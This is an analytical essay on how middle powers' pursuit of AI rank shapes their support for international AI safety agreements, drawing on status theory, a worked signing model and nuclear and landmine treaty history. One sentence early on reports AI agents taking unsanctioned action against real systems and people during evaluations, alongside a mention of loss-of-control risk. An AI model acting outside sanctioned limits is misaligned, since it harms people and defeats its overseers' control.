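# How Middle Powers' Ambitions in AI Shape Their Stance on International Safety Agreements

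## The countries, the agreements and the question

A few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Other governments buy those systems, fund their own and try to limit the harm that either could do. Korea, Japan, France, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and India all want to rank highly in AI, and all take part in international talks on its dangers. It is unclear whether their ambition makes them more or less useful in those talks. A government that wants standing might seek it by hosting a summit and persuading rivals to agree on a common text. It might equally see such a text as a constraint on the companies it relies on to raise its rank. Or it might sign whatever others have drafted and carry on as before.

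### Frontier AI, and why its risks cross borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about biology and draft a contract, whereas a narrow one only does a specific task, such as playing chess or ranking search results. A definition based on size goes out of date as models improve. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by a group based mostly in Beijing, therefore defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no fixed threshold.

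Few countries build frontier AI. Epoch AI, a research group that rates models on a common index of capabilities, found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to at least the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a looser standard and lists 50 "notable" models for the United States in 2025, 30 for China, 5 for South Korea, and one each for Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. A model can qualify as notable by being highly cited or historically significant, and it counts for a country if at least one of its authors works there. South Korea's third place therefore shows very little about how close it is to the frontier.

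Compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, is just as concentrated. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written at the request of governments, sorts the risks from AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Systemic risks include damage to labour markets and to people's ability to make their own choices. Malfunctions include loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way of regaining it. That scenario remains hypothetical, but testers have begun to see related misbehaviour on a smaller scale. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security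 Institute reported nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

These risks cross borders because of how developers make and distribute models. A developer fixes most of a model's abilities during training, in one place, and every product built on the model inherits them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sexual imagery of children: the developer's training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce it, and if the model can, users can produce it wherever the model is available. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, for anyone to download. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the best of these open-weight models six to seven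 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that lag holds, when a country restricts access to a dangerous hacking model, it and every other country have about half a year before anyone can download a similarly capable one.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports three reasons why researchers prefer international agreements to national rules alone: the harms cross borders, checking compliance takes several countries because the chip supply chain is global, and states that compete without an agreement may neglect safety (a pattern often called a race to the bottom). Governments outside the United States and China can neither license nor tax most of the companies concerned. They also know less. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) points out that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI can do and how it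 fails.

### What makes a middle power

The term "middle power" long predates frontier AI, and scholars have never agreed on what it means. A Carnegie Endowment study cited by the Spanish Institute for Strategic Studies (2026) found no agreed definition, thresholds or list of members.

Some writers define middle powers by size. The Global Summitry Project's *Middle Powers and Middle Power Diplomacy* borrows three measures from the Indonesian diplomat Dino Patti Djalal: size (population and territory), weight (economic and military) and ambition. Others define them by conduct, as states that look outward, work through multilateral bodies and behave as good citizens. Robertson and Carr (2023), in *Is anyone a middle power?*, argue that the concept no longer describes real states well. Higgott (2026) thinks the good-citizen image was always overstated, and describes today's middle powers as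 pragmatists who hedge between the major powers issue by issue. *The Rise of Authoritarian Middle Powers*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes a new kind of middle power that undermines democratic norms.

Some states also call themselves middle powers. According to *Rethinking middle powers as a category of practice*, states that are anxious about their status and have no real prospect of becoming great powers adopt the label to set themselves apart from small states. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, recalls in *Australia's middle power diplomacy matters* (2026) that his successor, Alexander Downer, insisted on "pivotal" instead. The label became popular again in January 2026, when Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke about middle powers at Davos. By April, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*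 (2026), Britain's technology secretary was naming France, Germany and Canada as fellow middle powers.

It is safer to define a middle power as any state with real diplomatic or economic weight that is not a superpower, without reference to its behaviour. If the definition included good conduct, every middle power would count as a broker rather than an accelerant before anyone had examined what it did. A state's description of itself as a middle power is still useful as evidence of its ambition, but it does not determine whether the state is one.

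The term "middle power" needs a narrower definition for AI. The analyst Anton Leicht used it for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues found that this left out countries such as Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile, whose rules on AI matter for reasons other than wealth. They define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but can influence how others use AI models through its market, regional influence or rules. To identify frontier developers, they apply the threshold in a 2025 California law, 10²⁶ computing operations in training, to outside estimates as of 30 July 2026. They chart the rules of twenty AI middle powers and find that few of the rules are binding.

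France is a middle power by this definition but by hardly any other. It has nuclear weapons and a veto in the UN Security Council, which make it a great power in the usual ranking of states. In AI it has Mistral, which trains and releases general-purpose models, but their estimated compute falls below the line. Schwab and colleagues call France a boundary case. They also gave it the highest score in their sample on a composite of economic, military, diplomatic and technical weight, 8.15 compared with 3.42 for Kenya, the lowest. A French success at mediation would therefore not show that Korea or the UAE, which have no veto, could do the same.

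India is hard to classify for a different reason. It has nuclear weapons too, and more people than any other country, but it probably wouldn't make a list of only the most advanced economies. It belongs among the AI middle powers because it has a large market and hosts no frontier developer. It also has a different view of what safety talks are for. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, ties AI safety to inclusion and calls fair access to compute and data essential.

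Five more countries are useful for comparison:

- **Britain** hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its status is debatable, because Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Schwab and colleagues count it as an AI middle power all the same. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, wants Britain to use its presidency of the G20 to lead on global guardrails, but adds that it needs the United States and China on board.
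- **Canada** is a boundary case like France, on account of the developer Cohere. Carney has called for coalitions built issue by issue, in a passage that William Hague (2026), a former British foreign secretary, quotes with approval.
- **Singapore and Switzerland** have more AI researchers and developers per head than anyone else, which gives them expertise out of proportion to their size.
- **Saudi Arabia** is not among the twenty jurisdictions, but it has set itself the goal of becoming an AI superpower by 2030.

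### Wanting more AI and wanting to be ahead

The Saudi goal is a clear example of positional ambition, the aim of ranking above other states in AI rather than just having more or better AI. Rank is a positional good, meaning its value depends on how much of it one has compared with others. If every country doubles its compute, all of them can run more models, but none moves up in rank. Two states can both use AI to improve their hospitals, but one can rise in rank only by displacing another.

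In practice the two aims look much alike, because they lead to the same purchases. Many governments now pursue sovereign AI, meaning AI models, data and computing capacity under their own control. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* uses the term more loosely, for the ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests, and concludes that complete independence is out of reach. Many governments also back a national champion, a domestic company they support in the hope that it will succeed in its industry. A government may do either to gain rank, to earn money from exports, to please an ally that sells the chips, or because it fears being cut off. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* addresses that last concern, warning that reliance on American or Chinese AI could narrow a country's choices while leaving its formal sovereignty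 apparently intact.

A budget line for data centres is weak evidence of positional ambition. A published target such as "top three" is much better evidence, though it may be partly rhetoric.

### A ladder of agreements

Broadly, a safety agreement is any international text meant to reduce severe risks from AI. These texts differ greatly in their provisions, and it helps to rank them roughly by how binding they are.

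A declaration is the weakest kind of agreement, in which governments state a shared view and promise little. The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, for example, agreed that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI".

The next kind of agreement is a voluntary pledge by companies, though governments may organise it. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), for example, companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a danger threshold.

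The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a technical network that links the government bodies that test AI models, so that they can compare methods and results. These bodies are usually called AI safety institutes, even when their official names differ; the British one is now called the AI Security Institute. Members can learn a lot from one another, but membership doesn't give any of them the power to stop a model's release.

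A resolution of the UN General Assembly has a much wider reach, since every member state has a vote, but it is a recommendation with little legal force over what states do at home. In August 2025 the Assembly used one to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. When states vote on a resolution, the roll call records how each of them voted, which is some of the clearest evidence of where a government stands. When the Assembly adopts a text by consensus, there is no roll call, so a state can go along without revealing its reluctance.

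The binding treaty is at the top. The example here is the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which fits only partly because it deals more with human rights, democracy and the rule of law than with frontier risks. Eleven states from outside the Council helped negotiate it. Schwab and colleagues note that none came from Africa, South or Southeast Asia, or the East Asian mainland, so neither India nor Korea took part.

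Stronger treaties exist only as proposals. Scholefield and colleagues propose one that would set a compute threshold above which developers face compulsory audits, and would let a network of safety institutes pause development if the risks are unacceptable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as models, but acknowledges that states will not move to such a system immediately.

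The ladder ranks agreements by legal form, which is a poor guide to their content. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* reproduces the wording of the Seoul pledge, in which companies promise, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. On paper, this voluntary promise is stricter than what most diplomats would put in a declaration. A government could therefore help to move an agreement up the ladder while weakening its content.

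### How to tell a broker from an accelerant

A broker is a state that gives something up or makes an effort to bring others closer to a safety agreement or to strengthen one. An accelerant is a state whose actions speed up frontier AI development or weaken, delay or divert a safety agreement. Four questions help tell them apart.

*Did the state change the text, or bring in a reluctant party?* Good evidence would be a clause that one delegation proposed and others accepted, or a government that signed after refusing. Hosting a summit is not enough, because the host gets attention whatever the text contains. Negotiators rarely publish their drafts, so the answer will often be a guess.

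*Did the country give something up?* It might have spent money on a testing institute, imposed a duty on its national champion or quarrelled with an ally. An AI middle power gives up little by calling for strict limits on frontier laboratories. None of these countries hosts a frontier developer, so a rule that applies only at the frontier places almost no burden on their own companies.

*Did it comply?* A promise that a government drops a year later was never much of a cost.

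*Did the country's pursuit of AI speed up frontier development or weaken the agreement's text?* A country can weaken the text by getting a clause deleted, or by filling the agenda with other subjects until no time remains for safety. It is harder to establish whether a country sped up frontier development. A government that pays for a national model that ends up a year behind the leaders doesn't move the frontier, but one that builds a data centre and rents it to one of the leaders may well do so.

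Many states will do none of this. A passive signatory is a state that signs safety texts without changing their content or its own conduct, and it is sensible to assume a state is passive until there is evidence of something more. Korea, Japan, France, the UAE and India all nominated experts to the panel that advises the *International AI Safety Report*, as did the five comparison countries. This was useful but required very little of them. A state that signs a text it did nothing to shape, and then keeps to it, is a complying party rather than a broker or a passive signatory.

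These labels describe what a state does in one forum. The same government can strengthen a summit declaration in May, abstain at the UN in the autumn and try to attract an American developer with cheap electricity in the winter, and there is no sensible way to average the three. The labels also don't reveal motives. A state that clearly acted as a broker may have done so to please an ally or protect an export market. To attribute its behavior to ambition, one would want to see it act differently from a state with similar allies and industries that cares less about its rank.

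## How the pursuit of rank could help or hinder an agreement

Scholars of international relations would say that a government with positional ambition wants status. Paul, Larson and Wohlforth, in *Status in World Politics*, define status as "collective beliefs about a given state's ranking on valued attributes", such as wealth, military force or diplomatic weight. A government can buy chips, but it ranks as a leading AI country only if other governments believe it is one. Governments sometimes recognize a country's rank on weak evidence. France got its veto in the UN Security Council after the Second World War because the existing great powers treated it as one of them, whatever its material strength.

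According to Paul and colleagues, status can mean membership of a club or rank within it. The group that discusses frontier AI can admit dozens of states without demoting existing members, but only one state can rank third in the world. An agreement that offers membership is therefore easier for states to accept than one that affects their rank.

### What states pay for rank

The economist Fred Hirsch argued in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, that no amount of economic growth can satisfy the desire for distinction, exclusive access or leadership positions. Hirsch was writing about consumers, but Gilady makes a similar argument about governments in *The Price of Prestige*. Gilady argues that some public spending that looks wasteful goes on Veblen goods, which people want more as the price rises. Examples include flashy space programmes,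 weapons that a country doesn't need and can't maintain, and foreign aid that does little for the recipients. British officials argued in a 1952 cabinet memo that giving up the Falkland Islands would save money, but that the loss of prestige would far outweigh the savings.

If governments pursue AI for rank, some will build a national model even when a foreign one is cheaper and better, and telling them it wastes money won't dissuade them. But they might still have a reason to agree on limits. When two governments spend more only to keep pace with each other, neither rises in rank, so a limit on both would save them money without changing their ranks.

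The evidence for these claims is weaker than their popularity suggests. Renshon (2016) notes in *Status Deficits and War* that nearly everyone agrees that status matters, but that little focused research examines how and when. Eight quantitative studies between 1971 and 2010 looked at states whose standing fell short of what their power seemed to warrant. Four linked such gaps to conflict or a sense of threat, two had mixed results, one found no relationship and one found the opposite. Researchers in this tradition usually measured standing by counting the diplomats that other countries sent, which is a crude measure. They were also trying to explain war, so their results provide little evidence about whether a status-seeking state would accept limits on a technology.

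Freedman (2025), in *Can Status Competition Save the World?*, argues that states mostly compare themselves with others of similar rank. Canada and Italy, for example, probably care far more about how they rank against each other than about how they rank against Belarus or the United States. If the same is true in AI, Korea is competing mainly with countries like Japan and France for third place. A cap on the most capable models wouldn't affect that competition as long as all these countries stayed below it.

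### Three routes to a higher rank

*Status Seekers* (Larson and Shevchenko, 2010) uses social identity theory, a psychological theory of how groups try to maintain a good opinion of themselves, to sort the ways states pursue status. A state can copy the leaders in the hope that they will accept it (mobility), try to equal or beat them at what they do best (competition), or try to excel at something else and persuade others that this counts too (creativity). A review from Air University Press adds that creativity can mean presenting an apparent weakness as a strength.

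In the International Security policy brief *Prestige Matters*, Larson and Shevchenko apply the theory to China and Russia. In the 1990s the Clinton administration made entry to bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the G7 conditional on progress towards democracy and free markets. China and Russia carried out some reforms but remained outside, and they turned to competition. China tested missiles in the Taiwan Strait, and Russia tried to form an alliance against the United States but found no partners. Both then tried creativity. China sponsored six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, and Russia offered itself as a special partner against terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. The partnership with Russia soon broke down, largely, Larson and Shevchenko argue, because Washington refused to treat Moscow as an equal.

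Larson and Shevchenko conclude that China and Russia contribute more to global governance when they expect to gain prestige from it. That is plausible, but two nuclear-armed great powers are a small sample, and Russia had security reasons for wanting the Taliban weakened. The theory also began with psychology experiments, and researchers have found it hard to predict which of the three routes a state will take.

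Each route would have a different effect on an AI agreement. A state that copies the leaders will sign safety texts while the United States and China treat them as important, and will lose interest if those two do. A state that competes will pay for models and data centres, and will resist rules that might slow them down. The effect of creativity is harder to judge, because a government might try to have the best tests for dangerous models, which would help, but it might equally champion some other AI cause and fill the agenda with it.

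Freedman's article on climate policy gives a reason to expect that countries seeking status will prefer some kinds of AI safety work to others. He argues that green energy could become a status symbol among great powers because it is expensive and technically difficult, and so displays the strengths that already earn them respect. Building replacements for fossil fuels displays those strengths better than cutting emissions does. In AI, a national testing institute, which shows off a country's engineers and which a minister can open, would similarly bring more status than a company's decision not to train a model. Freedman also warns that competition for status may produce gestures instead of action and make lasting cooperation harder.

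### Standing earned by good conduct

Middle powers have traditionally had a gentler way to gain standing. In 1993 Andrew Cooper, Richard Higgott and Kim Nossal proposed defining them by their conduct. *The Concept of a Middle Power in International Relations* (Jordaan, 2003) sums up that conduct as seeking compromise and helping to solve international problems. Cooper called the method niche diplomacy, in which a state with limited means picks a few issues and builds coalitions around them.

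Norway shows how much a country can raise its standing by mediating in conflicts. In 1993 its foreign minister stood on the White House lawn with Bill Clinton, Yasser Arafat and Yitzhak Rabin, after Norway had hosted secret talks between Israelis and Palestinians. The foreign ministry later set up a peace and mediation unit with about ten staff and a budget of $75 million a year. Jan Petersen, who became foreign minister in 2001, had criticised this policy in opposition. In office, he found that his British counterpart wanted to begin their meeting with Sri Lanka, where Norway was mediating, and that the American secretary of state asked about it too. "Peace processes make us interesting," he said in 2002, adding that Norway needed "a few products like that."

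Most observers now think the Sri Lankan mediation achieved much less than it once seemed to, but Petersen had his meetings before that view took hold. Mediators get credit during the talks, before anyone knows whether they will work, and so do the hosts of AI summits. A summit gets press coverage when it opens, but it may take years to find out whether the text changed what any developer did.

This kind of credit also loses value as more states earn it. In 2011 Barack Obama said that Norway "punches above its weight", but he said similar things about Denmark, the Netherlands, Ireland and the Philippines. The first few governments to back a safety agreement should therefore gain more credit than the fiftieth. Once nearly all of a state's peers have signed, it may feel pressure to join because staying out begins to look bad. Norway is an unusually favourable case, because it is very rich and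 many Norwegians believed in the policy for its own sake.

Jordaan doubts that such good conduct is ever entirely selfless. Middle powers benefit from a stable world in which they are already fairly comfortable, so they help keep it stable. He distinguishes traditional middle powers, such as Canada, Norway and Australia, from emerging ones, such as Brazil, South Africa and Malaysia. The traditional ones are rich, equal societies that make concessions to calm demands for change. The emerging ones are poorer and less equal but have influence in their regions, and they want the rules reformed in their favour, though not overturned. In AI, one would expect a traditional middle power to promote the leaders' safety rules with small adjustments, and an emerging one to ask for something in return, such as access to compute.

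Jordaan also observes that leaders of emerging middle powers like "heroic" diplomacy, partly because approval abroad strengthens them at home. Nelson Mandela, for example, tried to mediate in the Palestinian conflict, Northern Ireland and Zaire, without much success. Once a state has established its reputation, its leaders become less involved and its diplomats take on more routine work. A newcomer to AI diplomacy might prefer one large summit to years of comparing methods for testing AI.

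The theory fits Korea, Japan, France, the UAE and India badly. Jordaan excludes India because it is a non-Western nuclear power, and most Middle Eastern states because spreading democracy is not a priority for them. He puts Korea, Japan and France in neither group. Higgott, who helped propose the behavioural definition, now says that great powers, above all the United States, have little patience with "do-gooders" and expect support from their allies. That would reduce the reward for good conduct, at least in Washington.

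### Freezes and ceilings

Whether a limit protects a state's rank depends on how the negotiators design it. Suppose one country scores 100 on some measure of AI capability, a second scores 90 and a third 60. A freeze would hold all three where they are. The country at 90 might welcome that if it were afraid of slipping, but the country at 60 would be accepting third place permanently. A ceiling of 100 would at first stop only the leader and leave the others free to catch up, so in theory a latecomer should prefer it to a freeze.

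In practice a latecomer may distrust both. A leader that stops at the ceiling keeps its chips, customers and experienced engineers, and the latecomer has to trust that someone will enforce the ceiling against the leader. India has long made a related complaint about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government's view of a ceiling therefore depends largely on where it expects its companies to be in a few years. If it thinks they will never reach the threshold, it gives up almost nothing by accepting a ceiling that restrains more advanced countries. If it believes its own claims that they will join the leaders, it will see the ceiling as a barrier.

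### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how these pressures combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and the units are arbitrary. Suppose that a state signs a text if

B + ΔpL > qC

Here B is the diplomatic credit the state gets for signing, Δp is the fall in the chance of a disaster, and L is the loss the state would suffer in one. On the right side, q is the chance that the limit binds the state's own developers, and C is the harm to the state if it does, including any loss of rank. If B = 2, Δp = 0.01, L = 100 and C = 10, the left side is 2 + 1 = 3, so the state signs only when q is below 0.3.

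| Text on offer | q | Benefit (B + ΔpL) | Expected cost (qC) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration with little force | 0.1 | 3 | 1 | Signs, with 2 to spare |
| Binding cap | 0.6 | 3 | 6 | Refuses, 3 short |

Two-thirds of the benefit here is credit. Without the credit, the state would sign only when q was below 0.1. If the text did nothing for safety (Δp = 0), the state would still sign whenever q was below 0.2. A long list of signatures on a declaration is therefore poor evidence that the signatories expect it to reduce danger.

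The state would favor the binding cap only if its diplomats received more than 5 units of credit instead of 2, or if the cap lowered the chance of disaster by more than four percentage points instead of one. A middle power acting alone can rarely expect its signature to reduce the risk that much. It has more reason to sign if the cap can't take effect without it.

Suppose the state becomes more ambitious and cares twice as much about both the credit and the cost to its developers, so that B rises to 4 and C to 20. The state now has 3 units to spare on the declaration instead of 2, but falls 7 short on the binding cap instead of 3. It now stops signing the cap once q passes 0.25, rather than 0.3. Ambition would probably raise q as well, because a government that invests heavily in a national champion makes that champion more likely to reach the limit one day. Ambition can therefore make a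 state more willing to sign weak agreements and less willing to sign strong ones. This result depends on the numbers. If ambition raised only the value of credit, it would make the state more willing to sign both kinds.

The calculation also suggests that a status-seeking host has a reason to soften the text, because its credit depends partly on how many governments sign, and they sign more readily when q is low. That reason weakens if the audience pays attention to content and ridicules an empty declaration. A state that helps draft the agreement could also set the threshold just above its own champion, which would lower q for itself while keeping the limit strict for the leaders. Poor enforcement would have a similar effect, because a cap that nobody checks constrains states little more than a declaration does.

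### Telling status apart from other motives

Governments have reasons besides rank to sign or refuse, and each affects the same calculation. A government that cares about profit will mostly look at C, the cost to its companies. Pressure from an ally changes B, because the credit that matters then comes from that ally. A government worried about security will give more weight to L, the loss from a disaster, though it may also fear that limits would leave it weaker than a neighbour, which raises C. A signature alone therefore doesn't show which motive led a government to sign, though other evidence can help.

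| Motive | What would count as evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Status | The government pays for visible roles that bring it no income or protection. It tries harder when a peer gets ahead, and loses interest once every peer has the same role. |
| Profit | Its position follows the business of its own companies. It opposes rules that would hurt them and accepts equally strict rules that would not, whoever gets the credit. |
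| Alliance pressure | Its position changes soon after its ally's position does, although nothing has changed in its own industry or government. |
| Security | It supports inspections and information-sharing that the public never hears about. It reacts to incidents and military threats more than to rankings. |

Of these tests, the one for alliance pressure is the easiest to apply, because the positions of the United States are public and change with its governments. Higgott notes that Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for security while they cultivate economic ties with China. If either signs a text that the United States supports, any of the four motives could explain the decision, but alliance pressure is an unlikely reason for signing a text that the United States has rejected.

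Profit and status are much harder to separate, because status can be a way of making money. Knut Vollebæk, a Norwegian foreign minister in the 1990s, said that Norway's work in the Middle East and Africa had made him interesting to the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright. She asked for Norway's help in Haiti, and because Norway gave it, he could after a while "speak about salmon and other things". If a government seeks status in order to sell fish or cloud computing, its diplomacy will look like status-seeking even though its aim is commercial. One sign that a government wants rank for its own sake would be that it continues its diplomacy even when no sales follow. Some scholars think this is true of Norway, since it is often hard to say what influence the country gained from its efforts. But a government may also continue because it misjudges what its diplomacy will bring in.

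The most useful cases are those in which only a state's ambition changes. A new government might announce that it wants to be among the top three in AI while its allies, industries and neighbours stay the same. If its delegates then begin to bid for summits or object to binding limits, the ambition is a reasonable explanation. It would also help to compare what a delegation argues in public and in private, because a state that mainly wants recognition has less reason to make an effort in private. Historians can often make that comparison once the archives open, but most records of talks on AI are still closed.

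In a doctoral thesis, Beaumont examines how people within a country use claims about its international standing to defend or attack a policy. One case is the American position in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between 1969 and 1980. There is plenty of this kind of evidence for AI, since ministers often talk about rankings. However, it mainly shows which arguments ministers expect to work on voters. A minister who cares only about jobs may still promise to make the country third in the world.

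## What nuclear and landmine treaties show about status-seeking states

When governments considered limits on nuclear weapons and landmines, several states with great ambitions and limited means had to decide whether an agreement would help or hurt their international status. Each government also had other reasons for its choice, so these cases are better evidence of how status can affect a decision than of how much it mattered.

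### India's case against an unequal order

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divides states into two classes. Those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons. All other members must renounce nuclear weapons and open their nuclear facilities to international inspectors. India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join only as a state without weapons, and it refused.

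Mistry (1998), in *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, describes how India sought standing both by speaking for the nuclear "have-nots" and by keeping its own nuclear option as a symbol of prestige, so that others would treat it as a potential "have". Joining the treaty would have ended that option while neighbouring China kept its arsenal.

A ban on all nuclear tests looked fairer, because it would apply to everyone. India had called for a halt to testing as early as 1954, and when negotiations on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty began in 1994, it raised mainly technical points. Then, in May 1995, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely without setting a deadline for disarmament. India now demanded that the test ban commit the nuclear powers to eliminating their weapons within a fixed period. It also wanted to prohibit the laboratory experiments that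 would let them keep improving those weapons. Its diplomats argued that without such terms, the ban would only stop newcomers.

In June 1996 India announced that it would not sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Eight days later, a new clause in the draft required 44 named states, including India, to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. India saw this as an attack on its sovereignty. In August it blocked the text at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. The American ambassador responded that India merely wanted to keep its nuclear option, according to RFE/RL (1996). Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. India declared that it would "never sign this unequal Treaty, not now, not later."

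The ambassador's explanation has some merit. Many other non-aligned states made the same complaint about disarmament, and most of them signed, but few had a weapons option to lose. Ambition doesn't explain the timing, though, since India was presumably just as ambitious when it supported the treaty in 1994. Mistry attributes much of the change to the May 1996 election, which produced a weak coalition that gained from opposing an unpopular treaty. Indian officials also worried about China and Pakistan.

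In May 1998 India tested more weapons and declared itself a nuclear power. That September its prime minister told the UN that India was ready to conclude talks on joining the test ban, but India did not sign. A freeze is easier to accept once a state has reached the status it wants, although India also faced sanctions by then and had reason to sound conciliatory.

### France's refusal of a treaty that favoured it

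France qualified from the start for the privileged status that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives nuclear-weapon states, but it still stayed out for 24 years. In 1968 it promised the UN General Assembly that it would behave exactly like the states that joined. In its accession bill, the Sénat's *Projet de loi autorisant l'adhésion au Traité sur la non-prolifération* (1992), the government recalled that other powers had negotiated the treaty in a committee where France did not sit, and that many developing countries considered it discriminatory. The Los Angeles Times' *After 2 Decades, France to Sign Nuclear Weapons Pact* (1991) attributed the refusal to a nationalistic desire for an independent nuclear force.

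But the treaty would not have limited that force. In 1992 the government assured parliament that joining would add no constraints or controls and that France could keep testing. Staying out had therefore protected France's image of independence rather than its weapons.

That image was probably worth less by the time France joined in August 1992. The treaty had 145 parties. After France announced its decision in June 1991, China was the only permanent member of the Security Council that had not agreed to join, and two months later it said it would sign too. This looks like the pressure that builds on a state once nearly all its peers have joined. The French government gave other reasons for its decision, including the Gulf War, the easing of tension between East and West, and the prospect of a common European foreign policy.

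France had also adopted common rules for nuclear exporters in 1978 and tightened its own in 1991. By its government's account, France had long complied with a treaty it refused to sign. Refusing to sign an AI declaration might therefore reveal as little about a country's conduct as signing one does.

### Sweden's route from bomb to disarmament

Within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Swedish military leaders asked researchers how their country might use the new technology. Jonter (2019) describes the resulting programme in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*. Engineers designed the civilian power programme so that it could also supply plutonium, and defence scientists planned an arsenal of 100 tactical nuclear weapons. In *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, Jonter (2010) found that Sweden was only a few years from being able to build nuclear weapons when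 it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

The commander-in-chief had wanted the weapons for security, to deter or repel an invasion. Sweden sought status through disarmament diplomacy, and began before it had decided against building a bomb. In January 1957, newly seated on the UN Security Council, it proposed a moratorium on nuclear tests. That year 40 per cent of Swedes favoured a Swedish bomb and 36 per cent opposed it; by 1965 the figures were 17 and 69. From 1962 Alva Myrdal, a sociologist and diplomat, led Sweden's work on a new disarmament committee in Geneva, for which she later shared the Nobel Peace Prize. Sweden continued this work for decades, and in June 1993 it submitted a draft of the test-ban treaty, half a year before formal negotiations began.

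Jonter lists several causes for Sweden's decision not to build the bomb, including public opposition and American pressure, so it would be a mistake to conclude that Sweden traded the bomb for prestige. Jonter also doubts that Sweden would have changed course without its prime minister, Tage Erlander. Erlander's party was split, and he kept postponing a decision while opposition to the bomb grew. The United States gained leverage by letting Sweden buy and build American missiles. It also cut the price of enriched uranium and required buyers not to use it for weapons. Sweden had chosen reactors that ran on natural uranium to be self-sufficient, but after the price cut it could no longer justify their cost. Swedish officers also came to believe that the American nuclear umbrella covered Sweden, although there is no evidence that Washington told them so.

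Disarmament diplomacy gave Sweden a respected role as the case for building nuclear weapons weakened, and it may have made the decision to abandon its weapons programme easier to defend. But a state can earn that kind of respect without having had a weapons programme. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025) reports that Denmark, Finland and Norway also took up disarmament diplomacy, and none of them had a comparable programme to abandon.

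### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil competed for leadership in South America, partly through nuclear technology. In the 1967 talks on a nuclear-free Latin America, both insisted on a right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions. An inspection agreement would require each country to give up its secrecy and, in practice, the option of building a bomb.

Engineers made some of the first moves toward nuclear cooperation between Argentina and Brazil. In 1974 the director of Argentina's first nuclear power plant gave a Brazilian military delegation a tour and invited Brazilian technicians to come and learn whatever they wished. Relations nevertheless went through three crises, according to the Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*: a dispute over the Itaipu dam, Argentina's announcement that it could enrich uranium, and the discovery of shafts at a Brazilian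 military site. Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney decided to trust each other rather than spend more on the nuclear race. According to Nuclear Engineering International, experts from both countries then worked out a system of mutual inspection, and in December 1991 the presidents' successors set up a joint agency, ABACC, to run it.

Brazil and Argentina did not have to give up the technology they were proudest of. According to Physics Today's *ABACC to the future*, they are two of only six states without nuclear weapons that can enrich uranium, and their joint inspection agency, ABACC, regularly inspects all 77 of their facilities. Brazil's navy had its own prestige project, a nuclear-powered submarine. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, finds that the navy won control of the programme's resources while arguing against a bomb.

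Outside pressure is a serious alternative to status as an explanation. In the 1970s the United States led other suppliers in restricting nuclear exports to both countries, which gave the two rivals a common grievance. Both also had an obvious security interest in avoiding an arms race with a neighbor.

### Canada and the landmine ban

Canada took up the landmine issue after others had failed. At a UN conference in Geneva in May 1996, about 40 countries wanted a total ban on anti-personnel mines and 57 wanted only restrictions, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Anti-Personnel Mines around the World*. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then considered negotiating outside the UN with willing governments and campaign groups. He hesitated because it seemed "cheeky for a middle power like Canada", as he wrote in his memoir, quoted in the Literary Review of Canada's *A Minister from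 Manitoba* (2025). He launched the process that October, and 122 countries signed the treaty in December 1997, though the United States, Russia and China did not.

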